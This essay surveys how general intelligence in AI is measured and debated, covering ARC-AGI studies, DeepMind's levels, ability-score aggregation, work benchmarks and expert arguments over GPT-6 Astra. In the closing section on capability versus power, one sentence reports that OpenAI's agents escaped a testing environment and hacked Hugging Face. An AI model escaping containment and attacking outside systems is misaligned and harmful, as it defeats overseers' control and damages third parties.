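The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style puzzles about 16 basic concepts, with 480 test grids. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, presenting each grid as digits or as an image and allowing one attempt. Each model had to produce the output grid and explain its rule in words. The researchers then sorted the models' rules by hand, along with rules that people had written for an earlier study, into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the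 examples in some unintended way, and those that were wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct grids at medium reasoning effort.

| | Digits | Images | Images, with Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | 73.0% | – |

When the puzzles used digits, o3 produced the correct grid more often than people did. But even the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

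In one puzzle, for example, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by their code numbers and return the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but the code numbers are arbitrary labels, so a rule that depends on their order can fail when the colours are rearranged. In a row of three cells with the codes 2, 5 and 8, the middle cell and the second-smallest number are both 5. If the cells are in the order 5, 2, 8, the middle one is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

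The rule a model states might not be the one it used to solve the puzzle. Beger and colleagues checked for this and found that the model's grid followed from its stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they examined. The rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how the model solved the puzzle, though it could still have found the answer first and then made up a rule to fit.

The comparison with people has two weaknesses. The earlier study collected people's rules only for puzzles they solved, so nobody knows what rules they had in mind when they failed. People were also shown coloured images, while the models in the digit condition were given numbers. Someone given a page of digits might notice their numerical order too, so some of the unintended rules may have come from the encoding.

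When given the tasks as images, the models produced very few correct grids, often because they misjudged the grid's size, but a substantial share of their rules still captured the intended idea. A score can therefore understate a model's grasp of the tasks as well as overstate it.

Mondorf and colleagues tested newer models in 2026, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They scored grids and examined the models' internal activity instead of sorting written rules. They gave ten test grids per task, so that a wrong rule that happened to work on one grid would be more likely to fail at least once. Even the best model solved all ten on fewer than 24% of tasks. Qwen3.5-27B got 63.5% of all grids right, so more than 60% of its correct grids came from tasks where it got at least one other grid wrong.

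Those failures don't all show that a model learned the wrong rule, because it could have made mistakes in applying the right one. If it made a mistake on one grid in ten, it would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. The researchers also found that tasks with similar operations, such as recolouring or moving objects, produced similar patterns of activity inside the models, even when the rules differed a lot. This suggests that the models had learned some real abstractions, but that these corresponded more to operations than to concepts like "inside and outside".

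Neither study covers GPT-6 Astra or the other commercial models that saturated ARC-AGI-1 in 2026. The results for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 may not apply to them.

### What grids and closed games leave out

People take ARC-AGI as a visual test, but language models can take it as text, with the grids written as digits. Models' low scores on the image version in Beger and colleagues' study show how different the two formats can be. A high score on the text version is weak evidence that a model can find a kettle by sight in a cluttered kitchen.

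The grids and the games also leave out language, other people and anything that takes longer than one sitting. A teacher organising a school trip has to read vague emails from parents, notice that one child hasn't returned a form, persuade a colleague to come along and decide what to do if the coach is late. The following year, she should also remember what went wrong. ARC-AGI-3 is somewhat closer to such work because the player has to explore and work out the goal, but every game has a goal to find, and the player never has to negotiate with anyone.

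The small format also makes specialist systems easier to build. Cognizant attributes its result to designing its model around the puzzles' structure. For instance, the model preserves the grid's two-dimensional layout and learns from altered copies of the examples. The company says this kind of design can work when a problem has a clear structure, but that specialised models can't replace leading language models across every task. Teaching, for example, doesn't have a clear structure that engineers could build into a model.

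### General-purpose models pass too

The best defence of ARC-AGI is that general-purpose models now do well without software made for the test. Leading commercial models score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's Standard harness, which contains no strategy for the games. ARC Prize's competition for ARC-AGI-3 offers some support as well. Tufa Labs, which won the first milestone prize in mid-2026, used a general open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that played by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize reports that the team found hand-crafted tools made the model worse, and that its gains came from using images and better base models. The third-placed entry got its best score with all its extra components turned off.

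Cognizant's model shows that a system can do well on ARC-AGI-1 without general intelligence, but that doesn't mean a language model got its score in the same narrow way. Astra can write software and do office tasks on a computer, which TRM and AlexNot can't. The evidence that Astra is broader comes from those tasks, since its ARC-AGI-1 score alone couldn't distinguish it from a specialist with the same score.

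A system that uses no special software may also have had special training. During training, a model can learn to carry out the kind of refinement loop that Poetiq runs outside the model. Reasoning models already check and correct themselves at length. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The official harness would look the same whether or not a company had used ARC-like puzzles to train its model to check and correct itself.

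Defenders can reply that people train for tests too. A medical student who has practised on old exam papers may still be a good doctor, and her result still counts. Practice is a problem mainly when the score is compared with the score of someone who hasn't practised. ARC Prize's human testers had not prepared, and would probably have done better after a month of similar puzzles. Learning the format therefore weakens the claim that a model learns as efficiently as a person more than it weakens the claim that the model can solve the puzzles.

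A high score limits how often a model can be using the wrong rule. A model that regularly relied on accidents such as the order of the colour codes would fail many hidden tasks, so one that scores 95% must be using rules that nearly always give the same answers as the intended ones on the test grids. Those rules might still give different answers on other grids, since most tasks have only a few test grids. Testers could check by shuffling the colour codes and adding more test grids to each task. A model that had found the intended rules would score about the same.

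Even a general-purpose model that solves every grid and game in the intended way has shown only that it can handle small, self-contained problems with a definite answer or goal. A different test would be needed to find out whether it can also handle open-ended tasks, such as organising a school trip.

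## What other tests of general intelligence exist, and what do they show?

ARC-AGI covers a small part of what people can do, so researchers have looked for broader evidence. Some tests cover many mental abilities, while others use tasks that people do for a living. Researchers also use statistics to look for a common factor behind scores on many benchmarks.

### Google DeepMind's levels

The *Levels of AGI* paper by Morris and colleagues rates a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it can do that well. The lowest performance level is "Emerging", which means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The next three are "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso", which correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the highest is "Superhuman".

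From the Competent level upwards, a system is compared only with people who have the skill. For example, it would have to play the violin as well as the median violinist, which is much harder than outplaying the median adult, who has probably never played one.

In September 2023, the researchers rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI". These systems were Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics. The researchers relied on their own judgement because they had no set of tasks for assigning levels, which they said a clear rating would require. The mathematics part of that rating is now far out of date, as GPT-6 Astra has scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But without agreed tasks, nobody can say for certain which level Astra belongs to.

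The researchers also matched other definitions of AGI to their levels. They thought most older definitions fit the Competent level, while the threshold in OpenAI's Charter was closest to Virtuoso, two levels higher. On their reading, a system could meet the older definitions long before it met OpenAI's.

The second scale is much cruder than the first, because it classes every system as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and propose five degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these degrees depend on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are. A system that could do half of all office work would fall near the middle of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, but the DeepMind table would have to class it as narrow or general.

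### A profile instead of a level

Three of the people who developed the levels, including Legg, also worked on the cognitive framework that Burnell and colleagues published in 2026. It compares a system with people on ten faculties and produces a profile showing the percentage of people the system beats on each one. Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks that are new to the system and have been checked by an independent party.

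The framework has not yet produced results for any real system, and the three profiles in the paper are hypothetical. The main obstacle is a lack of tests. The researchers found large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). Many of the good existing tests are public, so models may have trained on them. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, they also launched a Kaggle hackathon to build the missing tests.

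A system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties would, in the paper's words, match "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but scoring above the median on all ten is much harder. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real share would be higher, but still well below half.

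### Scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored real models on ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing more than a century of results from tests of human ability. Each ability is worth 10 points, split among narrower skills. Long-term memory storage, for example, gives 4 points for linking pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. The sample tasks include remembering a shopping list and formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week.

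| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

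GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, followed by mathematics and auditory processing, and gained nothing in memory storage. Both models lost points on retrieval because they often stated falsehoods as facts.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still used these two models as its examples, although several generations of newer models had come out. Anyone can estimate a newer model's score, because the definition is a list of tasks that people grade by hand, with no fixed set of questions. This makes it hard to train for the test, but also means two careful graders could reach different totals.

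Memory would probably be the hardest ability to score in Astra. OpenAI describes an experimental feature in Codex that lets Astra keep notes during a long session and search earlier parts of it. Such notes could help with one of the sample tasks, recalling an address that the user mentioned in the morning. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one ability to hide a weakness in another. Their main example is a model that keeps a huge amount of text in working memory because it can't store anything permanently. Burnell and colleagues instead judge memory by how well the system keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism. A grader who followed them would give Astra credit for its notes, while one who followed Hendrycks and colleagues might not.

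The total also has no measured human baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 100% as the score of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is a higher standard than having a degree. Most well-educated adults would presumably score below 100%, so a model could match a typical graduate without counting as AGI.

### Should a strength make up for a weakness?

Adding up points allows a system to make up for a complete failure in one ability with strengths in others. Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine its scores:

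> average = (9 × 90% + 0%) ÷ 10 = 81%
>
> minimum = 0%
>
> geometric mean = tenth root of (90% × 90% × … × 90% × 0%) = 0%

The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. If the pass mark is 80%, the system passes on the average but fails completely under the other two rules. The next table compares this system with three other made-up systems.

| System | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
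|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 90%, one at 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine abilities at 90%, one at 1% | 81% | 57% | 1% |
| Nine abilities at 90%, one at 10% | 82% | 72% | 10% |
| All ten abilities at 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The balanced system in the bottom row ranks last by the average and first by the other two rules. A system with 100% on everything scores 100% under all three, so the choice of rule doesn't affect whether a system meets the strict threshold that Hendrycks and colleagues set for AGI. The choice does matter to anyone who uses a lower threshold or wants to know how close a system is to AGI.

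Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, because a serious weakness in memory or reasoning limits everything else. He recalculates the GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores under a range of rules, from the ordinary average to the *harmonic mean*, which punishes weaknesses even more than the geometric mean does. Averaged over that range, GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (He uses an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.)

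He also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although the model's zero for memory storage should make it 0%. He gets 16% because he replaces every zero with a tiny number to keep the mean from being zero. If that number were a million times smaller, the mean would be about 4%, so the 16% depends heavily on a technical setting that has nothing to do with GPT-5.

The same problem occurs when the geometric mean is applied to real test results. In the table, moving from 0% to 1% on a single ability adds 57 points, although a difference of 1% could easily be luck. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its average would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 54%. That jump would be reasonable only if poor memory had been limiting most of the model's abilities.

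Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to the ARC-AGI-2 results of two versions of GPT-5, which were about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things. ARC-AGI-2 scores reached 95% the following year, and a system could achieve that by getting better at puzzles without remembering anything from one week to the next.

The strict rules can also give absurd results for people. A deaf adult could score zero for auditory processing, and both the minimum and the geometric mean would then give her zero for general intelligence. Such rules make sense only for abilities that general intelligence requires, and someone has to decide which those are. Permanent memory seems a better candidate than hearing, because without it a system can't build on what it learned yesterday.

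*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a separate threshold for each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and scores a system by its worst result in each family. An evaluator could therefore set a high threshold for memory and a low one, or none, for hearing. But to reach the paper's AGI level, a system must also keep improving itself without help, which is very different from matching a well-educated adult.

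Scores also depend on how abilities are weighted. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses abilities from the same psychological theory but gives half the total to *sensorimotor* ability, meaning the use of senses and a body. A system with no sensorimotor ability and perfect results in everything else would score 50% there, but could score 100% under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out motor skills. Aguilera Briones notes that the theory specifies the abilities but not their weights or the rule for combining them, and wants whoever applies the theory to disclose those choices.

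### Tests of paid work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so the tests most relevant to that definition use tasks that someone would pay for. Three of the best-known tests grade the work differently.

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025 to test models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons where they rate the model's work at least as good. The best model scored about 48% at launch, and OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 that December. OpenAI's launch table for Astra in September 2026 does not include GDPval.

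*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including animation, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best system passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six. That result is from October 2025, before any of the 2026 models, so it shows little about what Astra could do.

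The two tests came out within weeks of each other, and their results could both be accurate even though they look contradictory, because the tasks differ. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and a model can often complete it with a document or spreadsheet. The other test's freelance projects are usually longer and may require several kinds of software, and one unusable file can ruin a project. A system might write a good brief for a kitchen renovation but be unable to produce drawings that a builder could use. Neither result gives the share of all paid work that AI can do.

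*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) introduces a test that covers more of the economy. More than 250 industry experts helped build over 1,000 tasks with checkable outcomes in 55 fields. The researchers chose the fields using the US government's classification of occupations. When the test came out in June, common combinations of models and harnesses fully completed, on average, less than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier.

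In September, OpenAI published much higher scores for the same benchmark, with 59.3% for Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These can't be compared directly with the June figure of 1%, which is an average over many systems, covers only the hardest tasks and gives no credit for partly finished work. OpenAI's table does not specify the tier or scoring rule used.

Partial credit can raise a score considerably. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a system meets each one 90% of the time. With partial credit it would score 90%, but if its mistakes were unrelated, it would meet all ten only about 35% of the time. Partial credit reflects the average quality of the work, while a full pass depends on the weakest part. Which measure is more useful depends on the customer, since a manager may be glad to have a report that is 90% finished, but someone filing a tax return needs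 every total to be right.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that each task in tests like GDPval ends once the system has reached its goal, so these tests don't show whether it can recover from unexpected failures or use its past experience to make better decisions. A bookkeeper who puts an invoice in the wrong month in March has to find and correct the mistake in April, and much of her value comes from doing this reliably. None of the three tests covers physical work either, so even a perfect score on all of them would leave a large part of the work in the Charter's definition untested.

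### Does AI have a general factor?

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic and puzzles. Psychologists summarise the pattern with a single number called the *general factor*, or *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without referring to this research, although the research includes a definition of the term.

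In a 2024 study of 591 language models and 12 tests, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that models that scored well on one test tended to score well on the others, strongly enough to suggest a general factor in AI as well. They left open whether that factor represents intelligence or just achievement, meaning what the models had learned in training.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the same pattern to combine many benchmarks into one number. Epoch gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is:

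> score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should score 73%, and one with a capability of 140 should score 27%. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Epoch can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. It can also track progress after older benchmarks become saturated.

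The scale has no natural zero and no score that represents human ability. Epoch AI set GPT-5's score at 150 and scores other models relative to it. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, and Epoch later put GPT-6 Astra at 167. Small differences mean little because the estimates are uncertain. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate is 155.1, but its range of 152.5 to 163.0 includes the estimate for Fable 5.

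A high index score is good evidence that a model will do well on another benchmark of a similar kind. It isn't evidence of human-like breadth, because a common factor describes how models differ from one another, and they can all have the same weakness. Consider three invented models:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Reading | Remembering last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0% |
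| B | 50% | 60% | 70% | 0% |
| C | 80% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

The first three columns rise together perfectly, so a single factor explains all the differences between the models. That factor would place C far ahead, although C can't remember anything from last week. The last column isn't evidence against a single factor because the models don't differ on it, and an index made only from the first three tests would leave it out. Similarly, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measured and got worse in none, but both models scored zero for storing memories.

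We can more safely use a general factor to guess at untested abilities in people than in AI systems, because nearly everyone has the same basic mental capacities. If a woman does very well on a vocabulary test, we can assume that she will remember taking it. We would have to test separately whether an AI system would remember.

The common factor may also simply reflect how much computing was used to train each model. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found a strong link between this amount and models' abilities. Spending more on training may improve a model's coding, mathematics and reading all at once, even if the three don't depend on a single underlying ability. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability rise together among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons.

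A single score can't fully describe the leading models, because their ranking depends on the test. In OpenAI's table, Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but Fable 5.1 leads by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

### A definition made of tests

Forecasters need a definition of AGI precise enough to settle a question, and a list of tests seems to provide one. In 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus asked when someone would first announce a "weakly general" AI system. To qualify, a single system has to do all of the following:

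- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person by exchanging written messages, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award
- score at least 90% on a difficult set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
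- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms of it, with less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be unified enough to explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game. This rules out four specialist programs joined together.

The list was sensible in 2020, when no system could do all four, but parts of it are now outdated. The exam is far too easy to be much use as a test of general intelligence. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 already scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, in roughly the 89th percentile. The limit on training data is now almost impossible to check, because developers train models on so much of the internet that few could prove a model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams. The last Loebner Prize contest was in 2019, so someone would have to organise a substitute and decide whether it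 was equally hard.

The video game could also keep the question open, because developers of language models have little commercial reason to have a model learn a game from 1984 under these conditions. A system might be able to meet the requirement for years before anyone tested it, and the date on which the question resolved would then partly depend on when someone ran the test.

A list of tasks can also be too easy. The psychologist Gary Marcus once proposed five tasks for AGI, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of these may show that a system isn't AGI, but passing them all might not be enough to show that it is. Once a list is public, developers can also work on each task separately, which makes success weaker evidence of broad ability.

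Metaculus has a second question with harder requirements, including a robot assembling a model car from instructions. Changing the first question's requirements would be unfair to people who have already made forecasts based on them, but a new question can correct its weaknesses.

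## Do researchers outside the labs think AGI has arrived?

Researchers outside the labs disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Some thought it had arrived well before GPT-6 Astra, some think Astra still falls short, and others think the question is badly posed. Much of the disagreement is about what AGI requires, so a new test score can settle only part of it.

### The case that AGI is already here

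In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, predicted that people would eventually recognise the flawed models of that time as the first true examples of AGI. (Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Norvig is at Stanford.)

A fuller case appeared in *Nature* in early February 2026, in a comment called *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. They start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They look for breadth, meaning ability in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance in each. According to Erika Johnson, who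 described the comment for the University of California, they argue that to be generally intelligent, a system doesn't have to be perfect, master every task, work the way a human brain does, or surpass people.

They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
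- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

Chen and colleagues think leading language models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because few people would reach it either. On the first tier, Johnson mentions a March 2025 study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they judged actual people to be human.

The comment also answers common objections. The table draws on Johnson's account and on the quotations in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers.

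| Objection | Reply by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Models state falsehoods as facts | People have false memories and biases too |
| Models have no model of the world | That requires only being able to say what would happen if circumstances differed |
| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence |
| Models don't set their own goals | An oracle that speaks only when asked could still be intelligent |
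| Models need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year |

The best part of this case is the comparison with people. We call a person intelligent after a conversation or an exam, without looking inside her head. Chen and colleagues ask why a machine that does better should have to meet a higher standard.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues in the comments on Daily Nous that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers. In principle, an enormous table with a stored reply to every possible message could hold a perfect conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin compares judging intelligence to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but a shopper who knew that convincing fakes were on sale would have to look harder. A language model likewise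 needs a closer look than a person in an exam hall, because we know it isn't using an ordinary human brain.

Maudlin's objection is partly about the definition, since he thinks intelligence depends on how a system works as well as on what it does. No test score can answer that part. His objection is also partly about evidence, and the results of late 2026 have weakened that part. A model might answer an exam question with something close to text it has stored, but that is a much less plausible explanation of how Astra played ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar hidden games.

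Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, yet call it human-centred bias to require control of a body, which people have. The words "almost all" in their definition leave room for this exception. But critics also want a system to set its own goals and remember new skills, and each exception weakens the claim.

Mark Gubrud, whose 1997 paper contains the earliest known use of the term, apparently agrees that AGI is here. Semafor reported in spring 2026 that the physicist who invented the term had recently said so, but it didn't give his name or reasons. The description fits Gubrud, and Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution* also names him as the coiner. His agreement is interesting because his 1997 definition set a high bar, requiring systems that could take over nearly any industrial or military work. But coining the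 term doesn't make him an authority on which systems meet it, and without his reasons it is unclear whether he was applying that definition.

The consultancy Forrester also says yes, with reservations. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies a definition the company published in August 2025, a year before Astra, so Forrester can't have adjusted it to fit Astra. Forrester looks for self-learning, collaboration and tool-building, and thinks Astra barely reaches the lowest of its four stages. That stage requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is much less than most people mean by "general".

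### The case that it has not arrived

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales responded in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, to Greg Brockman's claim about Astra. He said he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone can test this by looking for such things, but whether finding one would matter depends on the definition of AGI. Walsh was asking whether Astra matches all human cognitive abilities, so a single clear failure would be enough for him to conclude that it doesn't. Chen and colleagues require a system to match almost all of them, so one failure might not rule it out.

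Some critics objected to how executives had made the claim. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, specified a definition or test. Fortune reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim. These objections are good reasons to give the executives' statements little weight, but they aren't evidence about what Astra can do.

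Marcus's own case has changed since Astra. In December 2025, he said that language models lacked knowledge of how the world works, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He had also argued that the gains from scaling (training models with more data and computing) were fading, as R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reported. But the best ARC-AGI-3 score in the Standard harness then rose from under 1% to 62.7% in half a year, so progress had evidently not stalled, whether or not scaling was the reason.

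The Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, by gleem, reproduces what Marcus called his very tentative first reaction to Astra. He thought Astra was probably a genuine advance and that it built explicit symbolic models of the world during some of its most impressive work. He felt vindicated because he had been recommending such models for years. If he is right, one of his main objections to language models no longer applies to Astra. He now asks how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

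Marcus also wanted to see Astra try ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI system had done any of them. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. ARC-AGI-3 looks like progress on this task, but ARC Prize's games are turn-based, and "almost any" game would include fast three-dimensional ones. Another task is to make Nobel-level discoveries with little or no human involvement. Failing this task is no evidence against AGI, since nearly all humans fail it too. Forrester complains that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence.

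In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible, robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and that economic definitions came later. This doesn't fit the history very well, because Gubrud's definition already stressed replacing human workers. Even if they were right about the original meaning, that wouldn't make it the best one.

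They also argue that a model can produce the same answers as people by a very different process. In one study, language models often rated news sources as people did. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident verdicts. The study tested earlier models, so Astra may not behave the same way.

### Reliability, memory and open-ended work

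A system can be right most of the time without being reliable. Suppose two systems each answer 80% of a firm's tax queries correctly. The first gets every question about foreign income wrong and everything else right, while the second makes its mistakes at random. The firm can use the first safely by sending questions about foreign income to an accountant, but must check every answer from the second. Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their coauthors have proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

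People make mistakes too, but a commenter on Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly which topics she is likely to get wrong, whereas a language model's errors are hard to predict. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 weakens this concern about reliability for small games, at least in the Provider Adapter harness, because a model that often failed unpredictably couldn't score so high. The score is weak evidence about tax queries, where a wrong answer may go unnoticed for months.

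The objection about learning after training is mostly about whether the definition of general intelligence requires a system to keep what it learns. Critics and defenders can agree that Astra learns during a session and that, as Forrester puts it, the learning "dies with the run". In their AI as Normal Technology essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about systems like OpenAI's o3, which keep no new skills from experience unless the developer retrains them.

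The chess example in the *Nature* comment weakens the complaint that models learn slowly, but not the complaint that they forget, because the master who took ten years to learn still remembered the game afterwards. Astra's result also weakens the complaint about slow learning, because Astra needed fewer moves than people on most levels, but the test didn't measure whether Astra would remember the games a month later.

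On open-ended work, Quattrociocchi and colleagues point to AI's small economic effects, citing an estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years and evidence that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. They find these low returns hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But the figures are weak evidence about what the newest systems can do, because they predate Astra and because low returns can also mean that firms are slow to adopt a technology that works.

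Results in mathematics have weakened another of their arguments. They had played down AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems were obscure and had attracted little effort. The Riemann hypothesis is famous, and many mathematicians have tried to prove it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported in November that AI had helped to produce a machine-verified proof, 167 years after the hypothesis was proposed. However, it also says that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, so the objection that AI depends on people to decide what to work on still stands.

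### Is the question badly posed?

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in spring 2025, when some commentators were calling OpenAI's o3 a kind of AGI. They think that description isn't crazy, but that a company's announcement of AGI shouldn't change anyone's plans. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. An explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb quickly affected the war. They expect AGI to have no obvious moment of success and no immediate effect.

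One reason is that useful inventions spread slowly. Electricity and computers took decades to change the economy, because firms had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, however capable it becomes.

Another reason is that they distinguish *capability*, which is what a system can do, from *power*, which depends on what people allow it to do. Two copies of the same model have equal capability, but if one drafts payments for a manager to approve and the other has direct access to the company's bank account, the second has much more power. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can keep control of very capable systems by limiting their power. That conclusion looks less secure since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Information Age notes. The agents' capability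 let them gain power that nobody had meant to give them.

The essay also finds a problem with each main way of defining AGI:

- Definitions based on economic effects describe the world as well as the system. If the law doesn't let AI run medical trials on people, AI can't outperform medical researchers at their jobs, whatever its abilities.
- Definitions based on how a system works inside are hard to apply, because nobody can easily observe whether it understands or reasons as people do.
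- Definitions based on test results encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests without necessarily being useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect. This is a good reason not to wait for AGI before acting, but it doesn't rule out that a current system is AGI. Chen and colleagues could accept all of this, since they ask what a system can do, not whether it will quickly transform the economy.

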